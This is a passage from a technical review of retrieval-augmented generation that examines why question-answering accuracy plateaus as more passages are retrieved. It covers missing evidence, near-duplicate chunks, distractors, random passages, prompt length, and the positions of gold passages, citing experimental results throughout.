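The last row is lower than 49.1% because some hops could be answered from a passage other than the gold one. The hop-by-hop count includes 468 such hops.

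In the headline count, the system has the gold passage at 1,164 more hops than in the hop-by-hop count, but only 13 more hops have both the passage and the fact. That is suspicious, because in the hop-by-hop count the judge found the fact in 82% of cases where the system had the gold passage. Many of the additional passages may have arrived at a later step, so the judge did not see them when it assessed the hop. If so, the 27.3% consists largely of passages that came too late, and the hop-by-hop count is the better guide. In that count, missing facts account for 18% of the unanswerable hops, instead of 47% of the failures.

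Some facts are missing from the text. *ConRAG* used a lenient test, checking only whether the relevant names appear in the gold documents, and still found at least one unsupported link in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%). The true share is probably higher, because a passage can pass this test by containing the right names without stating how they are related.

Mo and colleagues attribute the decline with depth to missing passages, which are the more common problem under either count. Rephrasing a sub-question and retrieving three more passages helped only when the gold passage had been missing, raising accuracy by 8.6 points. When the system already had the passage, accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

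### Collections that repeat themselves

Wikipedia usually covers a subject in one article, but company filings, laws and patents repeat the same wording many times. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) introduces a test built from such documents. Its finance collection has 3,281 chunks of up to 512 tokens from the annual reports of six US technology companies. Of the facts Cho and Lee sampled from it, 63.2% also appeared in another chunk, compared with 1.4% in a Wikipedia collection of similar size.

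A language model wrote questions that each required one to four facts. The main measure, PerfRecall@10, is the complete-evidence rate at k = 10, except that any chunk stating a needed fact counts as gold, so a retriever is not penalized for returning a different copy of the fact. The table gives results for the embedding model Qwen3-8B.

| Facts needed | Finance, recall | Finance, complete evidence | Wikipedia, complete evidence |
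|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 32.4% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 8.5% | 66.4% |

If each fact in a four-hop finance question were as easy to find as the fact in a one-hop question, the complete-evidence rate would be about 0.901⁴ = 66%. The actual rate was 8.5%, because recall also fell from 90.1% to 57.8%, and 0.578⁴ is 11%. The exact rate is uncertain because it represents 13 of 153 questions, but none of the other eight retrievers exceeded 14.4%.

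Cho and Lee attribute the drop to near-duplicates, which fill the top k with repeated facts. In an invented example, a question needs four facts, each stated in five nearly identical chunks, and its wording is closest to the first two facts. The ten chunks for those two facts then take the first ten places. Every retrieved chunk is relevant, so precision@10 is 1, but recall is 0.5 and two of the needed facts are missing. Raising k from 2 to 10 could add about 4,000 tokens to the prompt without adding any facts. Choosing the passages as a set, instead of scoring each one separately, is meant to avoid this.

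However, repeated facts may not be the main cause. Among the three specialised collections, the complete-evidence rate was lowest for the US legal code (41.5% over all questions) and highest for patents (63.1%). The legal code repeats fewer facts than the patents do, but its chunks resemble one another more. Three collections are too few to settle the matter, but these results suggest that the greater problem is similar text that states different things, such as the same paragraph in two years' reports with different figures.

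The finance results also provide little evidence about bridge entities. Cho and Lee acknowledge that some of their longer questions read like lists. One covers how Meta matches user accounts, which change to a mobile operating system hurt its advertising, which laws restrict its use of data, and what the EU decided about the United States in July 2023. A single search has to match all four topics at once, but none of the answers is needed to find the others. Splitting the question into four searches might work well, whereas a bridge question has to be solved in order.

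### Which curve flattens first

Plotting the complete-evidence rate beside accuracy at each k helps show why accuracy levels off. If both flatten at about the same k, the extra passages mostly add tokens, and the remedy is a better search. If the complete-evidence rate keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the cause could be distractors, the length of the prompt or the reader's failure to link the facts.

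Recall is a poor measure of when the useful evidence runs out. The *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that retrieves from long conversations. Its recall had nearly stopped rising by k = 20, but its accuracy on 282 multi-hop questions improved until k = 40 and then levelled off. One explanation is that some multi-hop questions still lacked a piece of evidence at k = 20, despite high average recall. The report's error analysis cannot confirm this, because it counts the evidence as present if the system retrieved any part of it.

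Many systems filter or rerank passages before passing them to the reader, so the complete-evidence rate should be measured on the final prompt. *DetouR* (2026) splits this rate into the share of questions for which the search finds every gold passage and, among those questions, the share for which every gold passage reaches the reader. If the search finds every gold passage for 70% of questions and the filter keeps them all for 80% of those, only 56% of questions have complete evidence in the prompt. The filter could therefore be the cause of a flat curve.

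The test is also limited by its gold-passage labels, which miss some passages that contain the needed evidence. Mo and colleagues counted hop by hop and found that 15% of hops without their gold passage were answerable from another passage, so accuracy can rise while the measured complete-evidence rate stays flat. Plotting two-hop and four-hop questions separately also helps, because a combined curve can look flat when the two-hop questions already have their evidence and the four-hop questions still lack theirs.

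## What makes an irrelevant passage harmful

Researchers often use "noise" for all retrieved text that lacks the needed evidence. A model can easily ignore some of this text, but some of it offers a plausible wrong answer. The harm from adding passages therefore depends on what they contain as well as how many are added.

### From unrelated text to wrong answers

For the question about the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics, a random passage, perhaps about a parish church in Ireland, contains nothing that could pass for an answer. A distractor about an Olympic medalist shares the topic but gives no temperature. A passage on winter temperatures in Missouri is riskier because it gives temperatures for the right state, and a reader that overlooks the season will answer wrongly. A passage that states a wrong answer outright, such as a copy of the gold passage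 with 75 °F changed to 58 °F, is worse still.

*Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests readers on altered copies of this sort from ConFiQA, a dataset made by replacing key entities in gold passages with random entities of the same type. The altered text is fluent and on topic but false.

False passages are also harder to screen out than random ones. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model screened the candidate passages before they reached the reader model. When the irrelevant passages came from other questions, screening raised the share of evidence among the selected passages from under half to about three quarters. Generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder to distinguish from evidence, but screening still improved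 the answers.

Random and distracting passages also cause different kinds of failure. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions it could answer without retrieval and added one passage to each.

| Model version | Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
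| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Base | Relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base | Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |

The instruction-tuned model almost always declined to answer when given a random passage. A distracting passage led to far more wrong answers but also to higher accuracy. Which passage did more harm depends on whether a refusal is as bad as an error, and accuracy, EM and F1 all score the two the same. The base model, which had no training in following instructions, rarely declined, and distracting passages lowered its accuracy more than random ones did. Gemma 3 27B is larger than the small readers discussed here, so their rates may differ.

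### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score irrelevant passages on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into random and distracting. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p, the distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(the model abstains, given q and p)

The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage alone, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. A score near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, as it should, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly attempts an answer.

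At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Amiraz and colleagues use these probabilities to compute the distracting effect without having the model generate any text. They put the instruction, passage and question into a prompt that already ends with "NO-RESPONSE", run the model over it once, and look up the probability it gave to the first token of that reply. If the probability is 0.97, the distracting effect is 0.03.

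The score measures a model's willingness to answer, so it can count a model as distracted even when the passage hasn't misled it. For example, a model may ignore the instruction to abstain and answer correctly from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, assuming that such behavior affects all of them similarly. It is less suitable for comparing models. Falcon-3-3B had very high scores for most passages, but it often failed to follow the instruction to abstain.

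To study which content distracts most, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of irrelevant passage. They compared these with passages from four retrieval methods, taking one passage per method for each question. *Beyond Relevance* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues), a shorter account of the same work, reports how often each method supplied the most distracting passage, counting ties. The rates below are for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The Olympics passages are invented.

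| Type | Example for the Olympics question | Most distracting |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Athletes at the 1904 Games struggled with the heat. | 12.2% |
| Hypothetical | Had Chicago hosted the 1904 Games, the host state's summer average would have been 73 °F. | 18.6% |
| Modal statement | The host state's summers may have averaged 85 °F. | 27.4% |
| Negation | It is a myth that the host state's summers average 85 °F. | 28.3% |

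Related-topic passages distracted the model least, and they are the only type that doesn't have to mention a wrong answer. The other types mention one without presenting it as correct, yet the model often answered from them. Real search results can be more distracting than any of these types. With a standard retriever followed by a reranker, the highest-ranked irrelevant passage was the most distracting, alone or tied, for 49.9% of the questions.

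One such passage was retrieved for the question "When did the animated series *One Piece* first air on Cartoon Network?" (April 2005). The passage reports that a new English dub began on the same channel on September 29, 2007. This is true, and the passage names the right series, the right channel and a date, but it answers a slightly different question. Its distracting effect was 1.0 for all seven models tested. When Llama-3.2-3B received it after the gold passage, the model answered with the 2007 date.

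The seven models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, tended to be distracted by the same passages. The Spearman correlation between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 means that two models rank the passages identically and about 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely a property of the passage. That seems plausible, since any model that looks for a date near the right name will find one in the *One Piece* passage. But if the correlations pool passages from different questions, some of the agreement could come from famous questions that all the models can answer correctly regardless of the passage.

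The same passage can also distract some models much more than others, as the lower correlations suggest. One generated passage said that many people wrongly believe a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 1.0 for two of the 3-billion-parameter models and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### A distractor beside the gold passage

A high distracting effect shows that a passage can mislead a reader model when the evidence is missing. To test whether it also does so when the evidence is present, Amiraz and colleagues added one irrelevant passage to the gold passage for Natural Questions items. They called an irrelevant passage weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if above 0.8. They tested both orders of the two passages and averaged the results.

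| Reader | Accuracy with gold only | Points lost to a hard distractor | Points lost to a weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

A single hard distractor reduced accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. For every reader, the hard distractor reduced accuracy at least twice as much as the weak one. The prompts contained only two passages, so their length can hardly explain the loss. Counting irrelevant passages or computing precision@k would not distinguish the two prompts.

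### Why a better retriever can supply worse distractors

Among irrelevant passages, retrievers tend to rank the most distracting ones highest. Amiraz and colleagues took the top 20 passages for each question, removed those that contained or implied the answer, and averaged the distracting effect of the rest at each rank. The average fell from the top of the list to the bottom for every retrieval method they tried. Reranking the 20 passages with a second model raised the average in the top five positions.

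A retriever and a reader rely on some of the same signs of relevance, such as the right names and an answer of the right kind. An irrelevant passage that ranks near the top has those signs, so it is also likely to mislead the reader. A weak retriever makes cruder mistakes, which are easier for the reader to ignore. Amiraz and colleagues also altered the search to favor text close to the question but far from the answer, by subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's. The passages they retrieved this way were less distracting. When they doubled the weight of the subtraction, the average distracting effect fell to 0.08, because many of the passages were off topic.

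These averages cover only irrelevant passages, so they don't show that reranking makes results worse. A good reranker also moves gold passages up, so the top five should contain fewer but individually more distracting irrelevant passages. If a system gives the reader all 20 passages, reranking changes only their order and adds no distractors.

Jin and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether e5's distractors are more misleading than BM25's, which their sweep over k could not show. Every prompt contained exactly one gold passage. They filled the rest with negatives from e5, Contriever (another dense retriever), BM25 or random sampling, up to about 40 passages in total, and shuffled the order. The readers were Gemma-2 9B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

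Accuracy generally fell as the number of retrieved negatives grew. It fell most with passages from e5, the strongest retriever, and less with those from BM25 or random sampling. On Natural Questions, Gemini was robust to random passages but not to retrieved ones. On PopQA, another single-hop set, all three readers were robust to random passages. The collection consists of chunks of up to 100 words, so prompts with the same number of passages have similar lengths, and the differences between retrievers must come mainly from the content of the passages.

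The researchers illustrate the difference with a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria. They judged all five of e5's top negatives to be related to the question, compared with two of BM25's and none of the random ones. The example also shows a weakness in the test, which filtered out only passages containing the exact wording of the reference answer, "till September". One BM25 passage they marked as unrelated stayed in the test, although it comes close to answering the question. It describes south-west winds that bring heavy rain to part of Nigeria, and a wet season that ends in September.

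A stronger retriever probably finds more of these mislabelled passages. If a reader takes a correct answer from one but words it differently from the reference, the answer may be marked wrong, which would exaggerate the harm from e5's negatives. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Amiraz and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed passages implying the answer in other words, and they still found that stronger retrieval brought more distracting passages. Jin and colleagues found in their sweep over k that better retrieval can still be worthwhile.

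### Whether random passages help

Some experiments suggest that random passages can improve answers. In *Rethinking Relevance*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. Adding 15 random Wikipedia passages to four retrieved ones raised its accuracy from 18.66% to 25.30%. The often-repeated figure of 35% is the relative gain. The absolute gain was 6.64 percentage points, from a low starting level. The researchers suggest that random text helps the model focus on the correct information.

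Levy and colleagues reported a similar pattern on multi-hop questions. In a separate condition, large models improved as the number of random passages grew.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gain and traced much of it to how the experiment elicited answers. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or a refusal code if no passage contained one. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens, and the prompt did not use the chat format Llama 2 was trained on. Under these conditions, models often refused or were cut off even when given the gold passage. Some of these failures became less common as the number of random passages grew, so accuracy rose.

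Llama 3 8B was the most extreme case. Given only the gold passage, it answered 14.6% of questions correctly, and 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by an instruction to extract the answer. With 12 random passages, it answered 68.7% correctly.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the refusal code. The table shows accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages placed before it.

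| Reader | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, random passages lowered the scores of all five small readers by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 had not benefited even with the original prompt. The result still depends somewhat on the prompt's wording. With another revised prompt, which told the model to say when it was unsure, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from 14 random passages, while the other four readers lost between 0.5 and 5 points.

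Numerical precision may also have played a part. The original experiment stored the model's parameters in 4 bits each, and Llama 2's score rose from 56.5% with the gold passage alone to 58.7% with 14 random passages. In the runs in the table, which used 16 bits, Llama 2 gained almost nothing. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that precision does not explain the effect. Their results support this for MPT, an older 7-billion-parameter model that gained at both precisions, but not clearly for Llama 2.

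The 35% gain came from adding random passages to retrieved ones. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that experiment only with the original prompt, and used the revised prompts only for the simpler test with a gold passage. Refusals and truncated answers could explain both results, but for the 35% gain this remains an inference.

The original prompt also makes the evidence on distractors harder to interpret. Cuconasu and colleagues found that adding one distractor to the gold passage reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%, and that adding 18 reduced it to 37.8%. In the reproduction, one random passage reduced accuracy to 48.8%, a drop more than half as large as the one from a single distractor. The finding that hard distractors do more harm doesn't depend on this prompt, because Amiraz and colleagues obtained it with a different one.

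There is little reason, then, to add random passages on purpose for small models. It is less clear whether adding them helps large models answer multi-hop questions, because Levy and colleagues did not vary their prompts, and Mazuryk and colleagues tested only single-hop questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Passages that matter only in combination

These experiments usually label passages as irrelevant using rules that can fail on multi-hop questions. Amiraz and colleagues count a passage as relevant if it contains the answer or implies that the reference answer is correct. Jin and colleagues look for the answer's wording. Both rules would label the passage that places St. Louis in Missouri irrelevant to the Olympics question because it doesn't mention temperature, but a model that doesn't know where St. Louis is needs that passage to answer.

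The distracting effect would not distinguish this passage from the useless one about an Irish church. A model given only one of them should abstain, so both scores would be close to 0. A low score means that a passage is unlikely to prompt an answer by itself, which can be true even of a passage needed to answer the question.

Yeh and Li's definition suits multi-hop questions better, because it counts a passage as relevant if it gives partial information that directly supports the answer. But they had a language model label each passage by comparing it with the question and the answer, and "75 °F" doesn't indicate that Missouri matters, so the labelling model would have to work out the chain itself.

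A measure for multi-hop questions would have to take the other passages into account. One option is the change in the reader's chance of answering correctly when passage p joins a set of passages S:

V(p | q, S) = P(correct | q, S and p) − P(correct | q, S)

Suppose a reader model can't identify the state St. Louis is in without a passage. If S is empty, adding the passage linking St. Louis to Missouri barely raises the model's chance of answering the question correctly. If S already contains the passage on the host city and passages on the summer climates of Missouri and Illinois, the model can only pick one of the two states at random, and adding the linking passage might raise its chance from 0.5 to 0.9. The linking passage would add little in either case for a model that can place St. Louis in Missouri without it.

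The harm from a distractor can depend on the other passages in the same way. The Illinois passage is a strong distractor while the link is missing, because nothing in the prompt rules Illinois out. Once the link is present, a careful reader can dismiss it. Amiraz and colleagues considered a test of this general kind, adding the irrelevant passage to a prompt with a relevant one and checking whether the answer changed. They preferred the distracting effect partly because it takes little computation and needs no other passages.

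Measuring V for every set is impractical, since ten passages form 1,024 sets. Removing one passage at a time takes only ten extra runs, but it misses evidence that appears twice. If two passages both place St. Louis in Missouri, removing either one leaves V unchanged, so both look unnecessary.

Amiraz and colleagues measured the distracting effect on Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which consist mainly of single-hop questions. Their finding that plausible near-misses do more harm than unrelated text probably carries over to multi-hop questions, though the size of the loss may differ. A multi-hop reader can also go wrong at an intermediate step. A true passage saying that East St. Louis is in Illinois would probably get a low distracting-effect score because it contains no temperature, yet it could lead the reader to choose the wrong state.

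## Input length, number of documents and position

Raising k from 5 to 20 gives the reader more distractors, but it also makes the prompt about four times as long, increases the number of documents, and may move the gold passages further from the question and from one another. Varying k alone cannot separate the effects of these changes, so researchers have run experiments that hold some of them fixed.

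### More documents at the same length

Levy and colleagues varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt length constant. They started with the 20 paragraphs supplied with each MuSiQue question, about 2,400 tokens on average, and removed distractors in stages until only the two to four gold paragraphs were left. To make up the lost length, they extended the remaining documents with more text from the same Wikipedia articles. The gold paragraphs kept their positions. They did the same with 994 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, starting with ten paragraphs.

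Most models did worse as the number of documents grew, with losses of up to 20%, but the scores of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 barely changed. The table gives F1 on MuSiQue questions grouped by prompt length for Llama-3.1 70B, which is much larger than the small models discussed here.

| Tokens | Gold documents only | 8 documents | 10 documents | 15 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
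| 2,000 to 2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500 to 3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Within a row, the questions and the length stay the same, and F1 falls by 2 to 9 points from left to right. Scores also fall from top to bottom, but each row contains different questions. The questions with longer prompts may also require longer reasoning chains, so the drop down each column is poor evidence about the effect of length.

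Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate problem from handling long inputs. Their experiment shows that accuracy can fall when length stays the same, but the number of documents may not be the cause, because the content changes too. Each added document is a distractor retrieved for the question, and it replaces text that continues an article already in the prompt. For the Olympics question, a new article on the climate of Illinois is more likely to suggest a wrong answer than the rest of the article on Missouri.

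Large models improved on MuSiQue when given random documents, which supports this doubt, since adding documents should not help if their number did the harm. On 2WikiMultihopQA, however, random documents lowered scores considerably, so the number of documents may matter there.

Models also scored much higher with the gold paragraphs alone than with the extra article text included. Additional text can therefore reduce accuracy even when the number of documents stays the same.

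### Longer prompts with the same evidence

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, tested the effect of input length with true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. In one example, the first paragraph states that John's living room has a marble floor, the second states that Ethan Washington is in that room, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. They put irrelevant text around the two paragraphs to make prompts of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

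Padding the input lowered average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, from 92% to 68%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell even when the padding was just copies of the two key paragraphs, which contain nothing misleading and are impossible to overlook. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with these copies than with irrelevant padding.

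In most models, text from unrelated books did more harm than paragraphs taken from other questions of the same type. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg had excluded any paragraph that mentioned the same people or rooms, so neither kind of padding suggested a wrong answer. Their result therefore need not conflict with the finding that passages related to the question but not answering it are more harmful than random text.

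Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used much longer prompts and smaller models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They split each problem in two and inserted padding between the parts. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the padding went between the problem text and the answer options.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as it did without them. Yet its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

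Du and colleagues then made the padding less distracting by replacing the essays with whitespace. In another test, they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the two parts of the problem as far apart as before. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on MMLU.

| Padding | Llama, 7,500 tokens | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral, 7,500 tokens | Mistral, 30,000 tokens |
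|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between the two parts | 21.4 | 24.2 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Whitespace between the two parts | 15.9 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Masked tokens between the two parts | 15.9 | 21.1 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Whitespace before both parts | 12.1 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

More than half of the accuracy loss remained when the padding contained no words. Distance within the prompt seems to be one cause, because the masked tokens changed only that distance. It cannot be the only cause, because accuracy still fell when the whitespace came before the whole problem and left its two parts adjacent.

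Du and colleagues link the losses to training, in which models see some distances between tokens much more often than others. A masked gap is also an unusual input. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama lost 50.0 points with 30,000 masked tokens and 31.7 with whitespace, although masking should be less distracting.

The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the title also needs a qualification. The copying test shows that a model can find the problem when asked to copy it, but not that it used the whole problem when answering. The MMLU prompt ended with "The correct option is", so the model had to choose at once, without first restating anything.

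Larger commercial models were generally less affected by whitespace. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that four more recent models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 9% to 15% lower on olympiad mathematics when the problem appeared in a long input or as one of several subtasks. Models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems, which suggests that irrelevant context could lower accuracy by shortening a model's reasoning, even without misleading it about any fact.

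### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can copy the evidence from a long prompt but still answers the question badly, one remedy is to separate the two steps. Du and colleagues first had the model recite the relevant text, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that text and the question.

The table shows Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with essays as padding.

| Tokens of padding | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
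|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6% | 49.3% | 43.4% | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| Recite, then answer | 76.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

Recitation prevented most of the decline. It also added 5.6 points when there was no padding to remove, so part of the benefit must come from something other than a shorter prompt.

The gains were smaller on a task closer to RAG. The researchers tested GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-input benchmark, in which the model must pick out the relevant documents. On the task that includes questions about two documents, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 71.2% to 73.2% at 4,000.

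Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the small models, because failures to recite the right documents made these models score lower than when they answered directly. Multi-hop questions make such failures likely, because a passage like the one that places St. Louis in Missouri can look irrelevant on its own. If the model leaves it out, the second prompt lacks a fact needed for the answer.

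### How much length matters at twenty passages

Twenty passages of 100 words come to about 2,700 tokens. Accuracy often levels off between k = 5 and k = 10, when the passages take up roughly 700 to 1,400 tokens. Most of Du and colleagues' results are for prompts several times longer. The shortest padding they tested was 3,750 tokens, the length of about 28 passages. At that length, the two small models lost 0.4 to 20.0 points with whitespace and 1.7 to 11.3 points with masked tokens, depending on the task. Their data don't show how much of this loss would occur at 1,000 tokens.

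Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg tested the right range of input lengths and found that accuracy dropped significantly beyond 500 tokens. However, the models are old, none was a small model of the kind discussed here, and the questions were artificial.

Tests with random passages estimate the effect of length on small readers more directly, since random passages add length but few plausible wrong answers. With their revised prompt, Mazuryk and colleagues found that 14 random passages lowered the scores of five small readers by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. These were single-hop questions with the gold passage next to the question, where it is easy to find. The loss could be larger when a reader has to collect two facts from different places, as in the true-or-false test.

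Length also can't explain why e5's distractors did more harm than random passages in the controlled test by Jin and colleagues, where the prompts were similarly long. At twenty passages or fewer, length is therefore more likely to be a contributing cause of the plateau than the main one. It matters more when a system retrieves whole articles or keeps the results of many searches in one prompt.

### Distance between gold passages

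Earlier research on single-hop questions had found that models use a passage best when it is near the beginning or end of the prompt, a pattern called "lost in the middle". A multi-hop question has several gold passages, which may be far apart. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested whether this distance matters on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Every prompt contained 20 documents.

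Two gold documents can occupy 190 pairs of positions among 20, and four can occupy 4,845 sets, so the researchers tested a sample. In five arrangements the gold documents were adjacent, and in three or four others distractors separated them. The readers were GPT-3.5 and two models with 7 billion parameters, MPT and a version of Llama 2 adapted to long inputs.

GPT-3.5 and MPT were generally more accurate when the gold documents were adjacent. The prompts were not especially long, since MuSiQue's documents averaged 85 words and 20 of them contain about 1,700. Position can therefore matter at ordinary values of k, even when the model's context window is several times larger than the prompt.

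Baker and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on the distance between gold documents as well as on their distance from the edges of the input, but their averages do not fully separate the two effects. The adjacent arrangements included positions 19 and 20, where both documents are near the end. A separated arrangement such as positions 5, 10 and 15 puts at least one document in the middle, so its lower score could be due to that document's position rather than the gaps between documents.

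### The weakest link

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of position and distance. Each prompt contained 18 documents, two of which were gold. They divided the prompt into a first, middle and last third of six documents each. In one test, both gold documents were in the same third, with the first at the start of that third and the second between one and five places later. In a second test, the gold documents were in different thirds, at the same place within each.

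The researchers used 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions, scored by exact match, and 402 multiple-choice questions from NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events that models cannot have learned about in training. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama-3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-8B. They ran Qwen3-8B both with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering.

On MuSiQue, moving both gold documents to a different third of the input changed accuracy by 8.3 points on average, while changing the distance between them within a third changed it by only 1.9 points. Ministral scored 29.7% with both documents in the first third and 18.7% with both in the middle third. With one in each, it scored 21.5%, which is below the average of those two scores (24.2%). Zhang, Meng and Collier call this the weakest link effect, meaning that the gold document the model is least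 likely to notice limits its accuracy.

Some drop below the average would occur even if separating the documents had no effect of its own, because the model needs both to answer. Suppose it detects each document independently, with probability a in the first third and b in the middle, and answers correctly with probability s once it has detected both. Its accuracy is then s · a² with both in the first third, s · b² with both in the middle and s · a · b with one in each. The last value is the geometric mean of the other two, √(29.7 × 18.7) = 23.6%. Ministral scored two points lower.

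The test also gives the first third an advantage, because when both gold documents were in it, one of them was always the first document in the prompt. When they were in different thirds, a gold document came first in only one of the six arrangements. Zhang, Meng and Collier report that accuracy on MuSiQue stayed flat across those six arrangements, but their results on 2WikiMultihopQA look different. The table gives accuracy on 2,685 of its two-hop questions by the positions of the gold documents. The last column averages several arrangements with both documents in the middle third.

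| Reader | 1 and 6 | 1 and 7 | 4 and 10 | 6 and 12 | Both in the middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.8% | 33.7% | 27.2% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.1% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 16.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.6% | 40.4% | 35.8% | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 37.7% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 31.0% |

Moving the second gold document from position 6 to position 7 takes it from the first third into the middle third, but lowers the score by at most 1.1 points. Moving the pair from positions 1 and 7 to positions 4 and 10 lowers the score by 4.5 to 8.8 points, even though each document stays in the same third and the two remain six places apart. On these questions, having a gold document first in the prompt seems to matter more than which third the other one is in.

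The distance between the gold documents mattered more on another 736 questions from the same dataset, of the same kind as the one about Lincoln's grandfather. With one gold document first, moving the other from position 2 to position 6 lowered Ministral's accuracy from 31.7% to 20.7%. Distance therefore hardly matters on MuSiQue, but it does matter for at least one other kind of multi-hop question.

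The best evidence for a weakest link comes from MuSiQue's 757 three-hop questions. The experiment compared prompts with all three gold documents at the start, with only the third moved to the middle, and with all three in the middle. For four of the five models, moving one document caused 70% to 91% of the loss caused by moving all three. The fifth, Qwen2.5 7B, scored slightly higher with all three in the middle than at the start. Ministral scored 9.6% with two documents at the start and one in the last third, the same as with all three in the last third. Moving a single document also separates it from the others, so distance could account for some of these losses.

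### Recognising evidence and combining it

A model with all the gold passages in its prompt can still fail, either because it overlooks one of them or because it notices them all but fails to combine them. To separate these failures, Zhang, Meng and Collier added a hint naming the two documents that contained the answer, such as documents 7 and 10. The hint should help a model that could combine the facts but had overlooked a document.

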